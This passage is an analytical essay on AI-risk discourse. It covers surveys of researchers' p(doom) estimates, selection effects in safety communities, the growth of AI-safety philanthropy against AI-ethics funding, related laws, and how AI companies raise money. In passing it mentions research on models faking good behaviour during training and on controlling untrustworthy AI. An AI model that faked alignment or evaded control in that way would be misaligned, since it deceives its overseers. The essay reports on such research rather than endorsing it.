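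The same beliefs can produce different p(doom) figures. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that AI takes permanent control, and that everyone dies in half of those cases. That person can honestly report a p(doom) of 10% or 5%, depending on whether "doom" includes a takeover that leaves survivors. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the collapse of civilisation as another possible meaning and notes that there is no standard method for calculating the figure.

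Researchers still use these figures. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) builds scenarios for an economic model from experts' figures, taken from a list kept by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. The paper calls the figures "guesstimates" and does not use them to make predictions.

### What AI researchers say when someone asks

The most quoted survey dates from 2023. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues, and 2,778 replied. Of these, 1,321 estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

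The mean is higher than the median because a minority of researchers gave very high estimates. If ten researchers answered 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 75%, the median would be 5% but the mean would be 16.3%, and the two highest answers would account for most of it. A journalist who wrote that "the average researcher" sees a 16% chance of doom would be describing a view few researchers hold.

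Other respondents got different wordings at random. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that the median answer to every version was 5% or 10%, and treats this as a sign that the result is robust. The 10% came from a version that counted only catastrophes caused by people's inability to control AI. Such catastrophes can't be more likely than catastrophes from AI advances in general, yet the median for them was twice as high. Many respondents probably had no settled number in mind. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* similarly argues that many machine-learning researchers don't seriously consider literal extinction as an outcome, and that giving a figure when a survey asks for one is weak evidence that they do.

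The survey still refuted the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried, and AI Impacts defended asking for guesses mainly on that ground. But the answers are now three years old. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, and in October 2025 it still described the results as "coming soon".

In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London report a mid-2024 survey in which they asked researchers to name their biggest worry about AI, without asking for probabilities. Only about 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use and 9% misinformation. They conclude that researchers see AI as a normal technology and that surveys like the one in 2023 hide researchers' uncertainty and diversity.

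The 3% figure is weaker evidence against the 2023 result than it looks. Someone can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. The London team also counted "alignment and control", "disempowerment", "advanced AI" and general "safety" separately. Adding these to existential risk brings the total to at most 12%, still a small minority but about as large as any other single concern. AI Impacts also objects to the response rate. The London team report 7.6%, but that includes everyone who began the questionnaire. The 4,260 people whose answers they analysed were about 4% of those invited, compared with 15% for the 2023 survey.

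Just over half of respondents to the London survey agreed that AGI is inevitable. They were more likely than those who disagreed to worry about existential risk or alignment (5% versus 1%), and much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Belief in AGI seems to make people more receptive to both the utopian and extinction narratives.

The newest surveys cover different events again. In May and June 2026, FRI asked its panel about a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). The MIT AI Risk Initiative has cited a survey of 272 experts that used a far lower threshold for catastrophe, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030*.

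| Survey | Event | Deadline and condition | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | Median 5% |
| FRI, 2026 | AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity | By 2100, if AI progress is slow to 2030 | Median 2% |
| FRI, 2026 | The same | By 2100, if AI progress is rapid to 2030 | Median 10% |
| Survey cited by the MIT initiative | Mass casualties or losses above $100 billion from dangerous AI capabilities | By 2030 | 21.5% |

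FRI would count a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity, but AI Impacts would not, because most people would survive and might still be in charge. A bloodless but permanent takeover would count only for AI Impacts. One very expensive cyberattack might be enough for the last row. Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that by November 2026 more than half of the researchers in another survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. People can agree on that policy without agreeing on the probability of any outcome.

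### Why experts disagree

One explanation for disagreement about AI risk is that sceptics don't know the arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that their beliefs fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool that they could always switch off, while the other saw it as an agent that might come to resist them. The least worried were also the least familiar with AI safety ideas. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that machines with almost any goal will seek resources.

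Field suggests that better explanations of the basic concepts would help. But worry could instead lead to familiarity, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the danger. About a tenth of the sample were safety researchers, most of them recruited through a Cambridge fellowship that Field also belonged to, and such people will be both familiar with the concepts and worried. The worried respondents were also slightly less familiar with machine-learning concepts, so each side could say the other lacked relevant knowledge.

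*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, which reports an experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute, is harder to reconcile with Field's explanation. The experiment brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk and had them discuss their differences at length. Afterwards, the concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The sample is too small to represent all experts, but it shows that informed people can still disagree after hearing each other's arguments.

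### How a group becomes alarmed without persuading anyone

Most members of an AI safety group are alarmed about AI, but this could be because alarmed people are more likely to join. It doesn't show that members persuaded one another or that everyone who studies the question reaches the same conclusion. If 10% of a hypothetical 10,000 researchers are alarmed, and 20% of the alarmed join a safety group but only 1% of the others do, the group will have 200 alarmed members and 90 others. About 69% of its members will be alarmed, even if nobody has changed their mind.

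| | Researchers | Join the group | Stay outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarmed | 1,000 | 200 | 800 |
| Not alarmed | 9,000 | 90 | 8,910 |
| Total | 10,000 | 290 | 9,710 |

Of the group's 290 members, 200 (69%) are alarmed. Outside the group, the alarmed share falls from 10% to about 8%. The two populations now differ widely in how alarmed they are, though nobody has changed their mind. Enthusiasts who join an AI company can create a similar gap. In the London survey, researchers at firms were more likely than others to think that the public worries too much about AI.

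To separate selection from persuasion, researchers have to question the same people before and after they join. Kestin and Soares did something similar on a small scale at a Harvard talk in March 2026, where Soares, the president of MIRI, was also the speaker. The 89 people who answered both times put the risk at 50% on average when they arrived, compared with 16% for the researchers in 2023. An hour later their average was 57%. The two surveys aren't strictly comparable, because Kestin and Soares told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Even so, most of the difference between the audience and the researchers existed before the talk.

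The evening also persuaded some people, mainly newcomers. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it. Results from one evening cannot show whether the newcomers kept their new estimates.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a longer study by FRI, compares two sets of answers, given nine months apart, from 264 experts and superforecasters who rated AI's expected importance by 2040 on a ten-level scale. The second time, 74% stayed within one level of their first answer. But the levels are so wide that credit cards and electricity are only one apart, so someone could change their mind considerably and still count as stable. The result is therefore weak evidence that people were stubborn during a period of fast progress.

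Selection could also distort the surveys if worried researchers are more likely to reply. AI Impacts kept its invitation vague, paid participants, and checked the answers of those who had thought little or very little about smarter-than-human machines. That group's median was 5%, the same as the overall median. This is good evidence that researchers already worried about AI did not produce the overall result, though nobody knows how the 85% who did not reply would have answered.

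### The charge of insularity

Critics say that a community built this way can mistake its own agreement for evidence. The publication Transformer, whose main funder also pays for much of the field, describes researchers, funders and employees of AI companies who share offices and homes and have relationships with one another in a few cities. A paper it quotes compares research on "scheming" AI to the study of ape language 50 years ago, when scientists who hoped to find language read too much into what the animals did. The paper warns that a small, overlapping group of authors who already expect AGI soon may make the same mistake with their own results.

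David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual venues. They tended to answer that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, that they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, or that they were too busy and nobody wanted to do it. The doctoral student with the 10% estimate argues that peer review is a better test than forum comments and votes, and compares it to Amazon, where teams don't have to use each other's tools, so the builders have to make something other teams will want. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes that researchers share their materials and let outsiders verify their claims, to reduce reliance on trust and reputation.

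Defenders can answer that outsiders chose not to engage with the field. Krueger says that until quite recently most academics wrote it off as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models, compares their attitude to the suspicion people feel towards someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Researchers could not reasonably wait for approval from colleagues who would not read their work. Peer review in computer science is also not a very reliable check, since overworked reviewers hand papers to ChatGPT often enough that a leading conference has condemned the practice.

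The community also argues with itself more than outsiders tend to assume. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interviewer asked 17 safety experts to give their own views of the future, without deferring to anyone else's, and to name mistakes their community had made. Their answers were divided. Readers also corrected FRI's 23% figure, as good reviewers would. But people who disagree about how to prevent a catastrophe may still both assume that one is coming, and critics who doubt this are less likely to be on the forum.

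Universities' past neglect of AI safety helps explain why the field became closed, but it is a weaker reason for the field to stay closed. Saphra now calls AI safety a "super, super hot topic" among students, and computer science departments have begun to take it up. Yet working professionally on alignment is still not enough to join the Alignment Forum, LessWrong's more selective offshoot. Applicants have to earn the trust of existing members, and the forum's suggested way of doing so is to post a lot of good work on LessWrong.

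## How funders built the field, and whether present harms lost out

For most of the field's history, a few rich people who already took the danger seriously have paid for its reading groups, fellowships and prizes. The institute that became MIRI was funded by modest gifts from a small circle, and its lead donor was the investor Peter Thiel. Campos and Schiff recount in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that Yudkowsky introduced Thiel to the founders of DeepMind and that Thiel became the company's first investor, which made him an early funder of both warnings about AGI and efforts to build it.

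### From $10 million to $1 billion a year

In 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on existential risk, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Seek to Advance A.I. for Good* (2023). FLI used much of it to fund 37 research teams, many of them at universities, where the subject had received almost no funding before.

Open Philanthropy, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, soon became the largest funder. In 2017 it promised $30 million to OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, partly to gain a say in how OpenAI handled risk. It also provided most of the money for the Center for AI Safety, which in 2023 published a one-sentence warning about extinction that many heads of AI companies signed. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, the foundation's AI safety grants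 between 2017 and 2024 totaled $336 million, about 12% of its giving, though the site's automated check could not confirm the number.

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype, has funded grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) since 2019. SFF organised $33 million in grants in 2023, $41 million in 2024 and $35 million in 2025. About 86% of the 2025 money went to AI work, according to *SFF 2025 Funding by Cause Area*. Tallinn's stated priorities include off-switches, liability laws and speed limits for AI.

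The field received two cryptocurrency fortunes in quick succession. One came in 2021, when Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute (FLI) an amount of Shiba Inu, a joke currency, worth about $665 million on paper. FLI gives away only a small part of its money as grants. It lists eight for 2025, totaling $7.08 million.

The other fortune was Sam Bankman-Fried's. His exchange, FTX, launched its Future Fund in February 2022 with plans to give away at least $100 million that year and perhaps $1 billion. By the summer the fund had committed more than $130 million to AI safety, pandemic prevention and the effective altruism movement. FTX went bankrupt in November, which ended the fund's AI prizes, and many grantees never received money they had already planned to spend. Administrators later recovered some of the money paid to other grantees.

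The field kept growing because its largest donor, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), kept funding it. According to Coefficient Giving's September 2026 post *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, more than in all of 2025.

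The head of that programme says it is hurrying because many experts, the programme head included, now expect transformative AI sooner than they did, and because organisations that grow now will be ready if many new donors arrive. The post adds that most of the work would be worth doing even if AI took longer. Still, it gives sociologists of expectations an unusually direct link between a forecast and a budget.

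Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which a small grant-making platform updates regularly, allows a rough total for the whole field.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1,000 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
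| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million |
| SFF | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | $32 million | $138 million |
| Total | $566 million | $1,852 million |

The totals are less reliable than they look. Coefficient's figure for 2025 is higher here than in its own post because Manifund adds a second fund for catastrophic risks in general. Several of the 2026 figures are targets. Longview has taken down the page that gave its $200 million goal, and by November the OpenAI Foundation had still not published a list of the AI grants it said it was finalising in June. The totals also count some money twice, when one funder gives through another.

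Coefficient accounts for 72% of the 2025 total, and Moskovitz's money also reaches the field through other funders. He provided $29 million of SFF's $63 million main round in 2026, and Longterm Wiki's *Longview Philanthropy* names Coefficient as Longview's main funder. A researcher with grants from all three organisations may be relying on one couple's judgement. Astralis and the German investor Jan Beckers are exceptions. Astralis pools money from more than a dozen donors and says none of them dominates, and Beckers committed €50 million of his own money in September 2026.

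The 13 funders' giving is still tiny next to what companies spend. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta put roughly $400 billion into capital projects in 2025, mostly data centres for AI, and the funders gave about 14 cents for every $100 of that. Companies also pay for safety work, though outsiders can only guess how much. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, published in March 2026, the columnist Parmy Olson reckoned that the people working on it might fit on one transatlantic flight.

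The next large source of funding may be AI companies' own shares. Anthropic's founders have made legally non-binding pledges to give away 80% of their wealth. Longterm Wiki estimates that between $27 billion and $76 billion will go to causes linked to effective altruism, assuming that some pledges will fail. A field that depended on Anthropic's shares would have a conflict of interest, because it would benefit from the company's success. Coefficient has started to guard against a similar conflict by giving the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation when it invests in a for-profit AI company.

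### What the grants bought

The biggest grants pay for research posts and computing. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that works on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Redwood Research is getting more than $70 million over two years. It studies how models might fake good behaviour during training and how to use a model safely even if it cannot be trusted. Epoch AI, whose data on AI progress many forecasters use, is getting $68 million over three years. Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who won the Fields Medal, received $10 million for an institute to draw mathematicians into AI safety. He received the grant 12 days after first talking to the funder.

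Smaller grants bring people into the field. BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, has made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million, averaging about $7,000, nearly all of them in 2026. It offers up to $200,000 to people who want to switch to AI safety or biosecurity full-time.

Donors also pay for policy work and journalism. Open Philanthropy was the main early backer of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which pays technology fellows and places them in congressional offices and federal agencies. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, another Open Philanthropy grantee, pays for reporters' posts in newsrooms. FLI's Digital Media Accelerator funds people who make videos and other content about AI safety. Since September 2026, it has given priority to three subjects, including the risk of losing control of AI.

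It is hard to tell how much any of this changes minds, because funders choose people who already share their concern. Sometimes the people evaluating applications share it too. Lightcone Commons, a new scheme that expects to distribute about $45 million in its first round, has confirmed 15 evaluators, including Yudkowsky, MIRI's president Nate Soares and Zvi Mowshowitz. They know the field well, and a donor would struggle to find anyone equally informed who had no stake in it. But choosing them makes it less likely that a sceptic will get a grant to show that the worry is misplaced. Government money may weaken this effect a little, as DARPA and the National Science Foundation now offer American universities awards of about $1.5 million for research on understanding and controlling AI systems.

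The latest full count of the field, from 2025, was about 1,100 full-time workers, up from 400 in 2022. Of these, 600 were in technical roles and 500 in policy and other roles. Dividing 2025 grants by the total gives around $500,000 a person, which salaries alone don't explain. Some grants cover several years, and computing is expensive, but the count is also too low. It covers staff at AI safety organisations and misses, for example, a professor who spends a third of the week on the subject. It also predates the funding of 2026. BlueDot alone grew from 6 people to 20 in six months.

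### Did present harms lose out?

Critics who focus on present harms have been somewhat bitter about this growth. Joy Buolamwini founded the Algorithmic Justice League after finding that commercial face-analysis software worked worst on darker-skinned women. In October 2023 she said that putting hypothetical existential harms first "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention." Some of the people she had in mind do put existential harms first. When asked that year about dangers such as biometric surveillance, FLI's co-founder Max Tegmark replied that once everyone is extinct, other issues "cease to even matter".

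Safety researchers tend to find the complaint baffling. Séb Krier, who works on AI policy, compared it to geothermal engineers being angry at people who capture carbon. Both sides argued very confidently in 2023 but offered almost no evidence.

The complaint contains three claims, about public attention, research money and staff, and laws, and any one could be true without the others.

The evidence leans against the critics' claim that extinction warnings draw attention away from present harms. After those warnings received wide news coverage in the spring of 2023, Google searches for leading AI ethics researchers and institutes mostly held steady or rose. In a simple statistical model of those searches, a surge of interest in extinction was associated with slightly less interest in copyright and slightly more in the Algorithmic Justice League, with no clear effect for most other topics.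 ChatGPT was raising interest in everything to do with AI at the time, so the model is weak evidence. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim directly in experiments and found that reading about existential risk did not make people less worried about immediate harms.

#### Money and staff

AI ethics groups have more money than they had before the extinction warnings. The Ford Foundation gave DAIR $1 million over three years in 2021, and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023. Its grants to the Algorithmic Justice League rose from $570,000 over five years to $1.33 million over three. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects. In October 2025, a coalition of ten foundations pledged $500 million over five years, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future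 for AI*. These sums may overlap, so adding them could count some money twice.

Pledged money also takes time to reach recipients. The coalition's first grants totaled $18 million, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Grants $18 Million to Advance People-Centered AI*, and went to journalism, policy research, public education about AI, and help for communities that want a say in AI standards. DAIR and the AI Now Institute each got $500,000, according to Causeartist's *Humanity AI Awards $18M to Shape AI for the Public Good*.

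The critics have fallen far behind the safety side in funding. Between 2017 and 2022, one initiative at MIT and Harvard on the ethics and governance of AI received $26 million, more than twice Musk's gift. But the whole $500 million pledge now averages $100 million a year, a tenth of what Coefficient alone expects to commit in 2026, and it has to cover the arts, labour, democracy, education and security. DAIR's founding budget was $3.7 million, about 2% of the grant to Resolution.

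The two sides draw on different donors, so a widening gap does not show that one took the other's money. The Chronicle of Philanthropy found in 2023 that foundations without technology fortunes, such as Ford, MacArthur and Rockefeller, were funding work on AI's harms to marginalised groups, while Musk and Moskovitz funded work on extinction. If Moskovitz had never heard of AI risk, his money would more likely have gone to malaria or farm animals, which his foundation also funds, than to research on biased algorithms. People with malaria may therefore have lost out more than DAIR did, though Coefficient says it is also increasing its giving to global health.

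In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of the total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213 over the same period, but their share stayed between 5% and 7%. Safety papers outnumbered ethics papers for the first time in 2025.

Ethics research almost quadrupled during the period when safety research was said to be crowding it out. Because the conferences were also growing fast, shares matter more than counts, but the share of ethics papers held up too. Safety gained share from other machine-learning topics. Ethics did a little worse at the general machine-learning and language conferences, where it made up 4.2% of papers in 2025, compared with 6.4% for safety.

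Fear of extinction may have contributed less to the rise in safety papers than either side assumes. Nearly three quarters of the papers concern interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or training models to behave as intended. Only 28 of the 2,182 deal mainly with controlling untrustworthy AI, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological weapons. Companies that sell chatbots have ordinary commercial reasons to want most of the other research. But Silva counted only papers from the main tracks of conferences, and the researchers who worry most about catastrophe often publish on LessWrong or a preprint server, so 28 is surely too low.

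Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers on AI safety or ethics. They found that 83% of collaborations were between authors in the same field, and that 5% of the papers supplied more than 85% of the connections between the two fields. If a few well-connected authors left, few of those connections would remain.

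In the same data, however, 51% of authors with at least two papers had used key terms from both fields. Keywords are a crude test, since an author can write "fairness" and "alignment" without caring much about either. Still, the divide looks sharper when measured by collaborations than by what people write about.

Safety and ethics researchers belong to separate networks, so safety employers are unlikely to be hiring established ethics researchers away. But students who want to do something about AI can now choose between a well-funded safety fellowship and a small ethics group with few openings. Nobody seems to have measured how many would have chosen the ethics group if the safety fellowship did not exist.

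#### Laws

Governments took up AI ethics before they took up extinction risk. Campos and Schiff note that official AI strategies almost always include large sections on ethics, which is unusual success for such a young policy field. The later concern with extinction brought a different idea of what a safe system is. In *Contesting AI Safety* (2024), Wang contrasts the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights with SB 1047, a 2024 Californian bill. Under the blueprint, a safe system is one that independent auditors have checked and that does not discriminate. SB 1047 addressed models that might cause mass casualties or enormous financial damage, so a model could meet either standard and fail the other.

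Legislators kept working on bias, privacy and labour after 2023, which suggests that extinction talk did not crowd out other laws. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered civil rights and workers as well as biosecurity, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". In the months around it, members of Congress introduced bills on privacy, deepfakes and workers' rights. In 2024 Colorado passed a law against algorithmic discrimination, though it later delayed the law, while California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from AI. The EU's AI Act bans some uses of facial recognition, regulates AI in hiring and credit, and sets rules for the most powerful general models.

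The critics have a stronger case about agendas. At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four round tables on risk concerned catastrophic dangers, and the fourth covered democracy, civil rights and fairness together. The organisers said that countries could handle those issues at home or in existing international talks, which is reasonable for a summit but leaves them off the programme. Vice President Kamala Harris objected at the time, asking of a woman whose abuser threatens her with explicit deepfakes, "is that not existential for her?"

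Since then, states have begun to pass laws aimed mainly at catastrophic risks. California's SB 53, from September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage these risks, and New York passed a similar law that year. Silva points out that most companies' published frameworks have triggers for biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but none for a model that treats Black users worse in housing or hiring. Nvidia and Cohere are exceptions. A state law built around such frameworks will have the same gaps. Other laws may fill them, since housing discrimination was already illegal.

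These are examples, and a critic or defender could pick others. Counting examples can't settle the question, because a legislature that passes one AI law may be more willing to pass another, or may decide it has dealt with AI.

#### What a fair test would need

Every comparison so far uses actual funding, but the complaint is that ethics groups would have received more without extinction talk. Suppose they received $20 million in 2022 and $30 million in 2025. If they would have received $45 million in 2025 without extinction talk, they lost $15 million because of it, even though their funding grew. Extinction talk could also have increased their funding. If fear of extinction made foundations notice AI in the first place, ethics groups might have received only $22 million in 2025 without it.

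Nobody can observe that counterfactual, but researchers could get better evidence about it than they have. Fellowships reject many good applicants by a narrow margin. Researchers could follow those people for a few years and compare them with the ones who just got in, which would show whether safety programmes take people from ethics or from banks and software companies. They could also ask new donors which causes they are considering and check later what they funded. The collapse of FTX offers a rough natural experiment, because a large source of safety money vanished for reasons that had nothing to do with AI. If safety money pulls people away from ethics, ethics groups should have found it easier to hire in 2023, at least compared with similar non-profits in other fields. But ChatGPT came out the same month FTX collapsed, which makes even this comparison harder to interpret.

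For laws, the natural comparison is between states whose legislators heard a lot about extinction and similar states whose legislators heard little. But campaigners choose states where they expect to win, and California would have passed more AI laws of every kind than Wyoming even without their campaigns.

### What "AI safety" should cover

Some philosophers think the two camps should never have been separate. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend what they call the Safety Conception, which holds that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI. Most safety researchers would probably accept this definition. It covers work on biased algorithms, stolen artwork and invasions of privacy, yet researchers often treat such work as marginal or as something other than AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that people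 use one concept to define the field and another to decide who belongs to it.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini concentrate on two habits that narrow the field. Researchers describe its purpose as preventing catastrophes from future systems, and they increasingly present it as a branch of safety engineering. Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend a broad definition as the most useful one, without claiming that it is what people already mean. They argue that it shows how the various kinds of work connect and makes people judge each project on its merits. The definition matters because a field's boundaries affect whom researchers read and work with, which projects get money, and whom governments invite when they want an expert on AI safety.

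Defenders of a narrower field can reasonably reply that specializing in one problem doesn't mean dismissing others. Cardiologists don't deny that cancer kills people, and nobody asks them to merge with oncology. A field with a specific problem can develop methods for it, whereas "preventing harm from AI" covers everything from copyright law to the mathematics of machine learning. Roytburg and Miller report a related complaint, which they call the scoping argument, that ethics researchers often recommend justice or inclusion without saying what an engineer should change in the model. Judging projects on their merits would not produce agreement, because someone who gives extinction a 10% chance and someone who gives it 0.1% will rank the same two projects differently, whatever they call the field.

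The cardiology comparison is imperfect, however, because cardiologists do not call their field "medicine". When one specialism takes the general name, ministers who ask for advice on AI safety will mostly hear from that specialism. Silva's evidence suggests that this advice would often leave out harm to people or social groups, which only 11% of safety papers mention, even in a sentence, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mention race, and none mentions Black communities. Part of the gap comes from Silva's definitions, which class most research on social bias as ethics. So Silva also checked the wording of each abstract regardless of its label, and found that of 254 papers focused on race, only 3 described racial harm as a safety problem.

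Several of those papers found that toxicity filters and hate-speech detectors make mistakes that fall hardest on speakers of African American English. Companies use such filters to stop language models from producing toxic text, and safety researchers regard them as safety work. The papers therefore documented a safety measure failing in use, yet they appeared as ethics research.

Some critics would go further than changing the boundary. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, argues that existential-risk scholars, backed by the technology industry, prefer speculative dangers from AI to calamities for which there is plenty of data. The backing is real, as the grants show, but an event that can happen only once would have no past data, so the lack of data counts for less than Grba suggests. Silva, on the same side of the argument, worries about reconciliation because if safety research absorbed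 research on racism and kept its present methods, it might reduce the subject to another automated benchmark. About 94% of safety papers already rely on automated measurements, and about 1% study people.

*Studying People to Study AI* (2026) lists four responses to this divide that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh identified among researchers: open confrontation, ignoring the other side, coexisting in separate compartments, and building bridges while staying critical. The third seems to describe most of the 6,442 papers in Roytburg and Miller's network. The most obvious places to build bridges are problems that both fields already study under different names. For example, both need to know why a system produced a particular answer. Ethics researchers call this transparency and want it so that a person who is refused a loan can find out why, while safety researchers call it interpretability and want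 it to catch a model deceiving them.

In another 2025 proposal, *Stop Treating "AGI" as the North-Star Goal of AI Research*, Borhane Blili-Hamelin, Christopher Graziul and colleagues argue that AGI is a bad guiding goal for AI research as a whole, whether or not it is dangerous. People who use the word appear to share an aim when they do not, as the earlier disputes over its definition suggest. The vagueness also weakens the science, because no experiment can show that a lab has failed to reach the goal. And it lets engineers put off deciding what a system is for and who should have a say, on the theory that a general machine will do everything. The paper recommends that researchers pursue many specific goals and let more kinds of people help choose them.

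Safety researchers can accept much of this and still object that it does not help them. OpenAI and its competitors are spending hundreds of billions of dollars to build very capable general systems, and would continue even if every academic stopped using the term "AGI". Someone has to study what happens if they succeed. Neither DAIR nor MIRI wants companies to race to build AGI, so the two sides disagree less about the goal itself than the tone of the debate implies.

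## How AI companies use the narratives to raise money and claim authority

AI companies have to raise hundreds of billions of dollars years before anyone can know whether their technology will do what they promise. Van Lente's *Promising technology* (1993), a work in the sociology of expectations, helps explain how they do it by arguing that promises turn into requirements. A company's promise of a technology attracts money, staff and allies. Funders want something definite in return, so the promise becomes a set of targets and deadlines. Meeting these usually costs more than the first funders gave, so the company makes a new promise, often a bigger one. This cycle doesn't require anyone to lie, and the technology may turn out to work.

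### What OpenAI promised and what it owes

OpenAI started as a non-profit, and its 2018 charter promised to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in the company. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes OpenAI's explanation from that month. OpenAI said it needed a lot of money for computing, and that the obvious way to get it was to build a product, but that this "would mean changing our focus". Instead, it would license its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft.

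Microsoft invested another $2 billion in OpenAI in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz (2026). Its planning documents from early 2023, which came out in court three years later, set a target return of $92 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). That is about seven times what Microsoft had invested.

Most later rounds were larger, and OpenAI's valuation rose each time. The table's figures for the 2024 and 2025 rounds come from The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Closes $122B Raise at $852B Value as AI Capex Surge Accelerates* (2026), and those for the latest round come from Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Raises $15B At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*.

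| Date | Amount | OpenAI's valuation |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | No figure |
| 2021 | $2 billion | No figure |
| 2023 | $10 billion | No figure |
| October 2024 | $6.6 billion | $157 billion |
| March 2025 | $40 billion | $300 billion |
| March 2026 | $122 billion, of which $35 billion is conditional | $852 billion |
| November 2026 | $15 billion | $1.25 trillion |

OpenAI's obligations grew too. Under terms it published in October 2025, it must buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services (OpenAI, 2025). In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI agreed to spend an extra $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over eight years. GeekWire found in the filings that Amazon owed only $15 billion at first. Amazon must pay the other $35 billion if OpenAI goes public or reaches a milestone redacted in the filings, but that commitment lapses if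 neither happens by the end of 2028. OpenAI filed to go public in June (ABC News, *OpenAI, company behind ChatGPT, files for IPO*, 2026).

The two cloud commitments total $350 billion, which is almost nine years of revenue at OpenAI's third-quarter 2026 rate of about $10 billion a quarter. OpenAI also had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion that quarter, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. The $15 billion it raised in November would cover about four months of such losses. It had sought $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion.

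When OpenAI (2026) announced the $122 billion round, it described the cycle as a "flywheel" in which more computing produces better models, better models make better products, and the products bring in money for more computing. Unlike the cycle in van Lente's account, a flywheel should eventually pay for itself. There is some sign of this, as OpenAI's loss per dollar of revenue fell from about $1.50 in the second quarter of 2026 to about $1.09 in the third. Investors who expect that trend to continue could reasonably buy shares without any opinion about AGI.

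OpenAI never mentions AGI in its March announcement. It cites 900 million weekly users, revenue of $2 billion a month, a successful advertising trial and a plan for an "AI superapp". In 2019 the company did not want to be distracted by building a product, but now it has to sell many. This fits van Lente's claim well, since the obligations changed what OpenAI does, but it fits less well with the idea that talk of AGI alone brings in the money.

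### The essays by Altman and Amodei

Chief executives make the grander promises in essays on their own websites. Altman posted "The Intelligence Age" on 23 September 2024, shortly before OpenAI's $6.6 billion funding round. Anthropic's Dario Amodei followed in October with "Machines of Loving Grace". *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compared the two essays and found the same four rhetorical moves in both.

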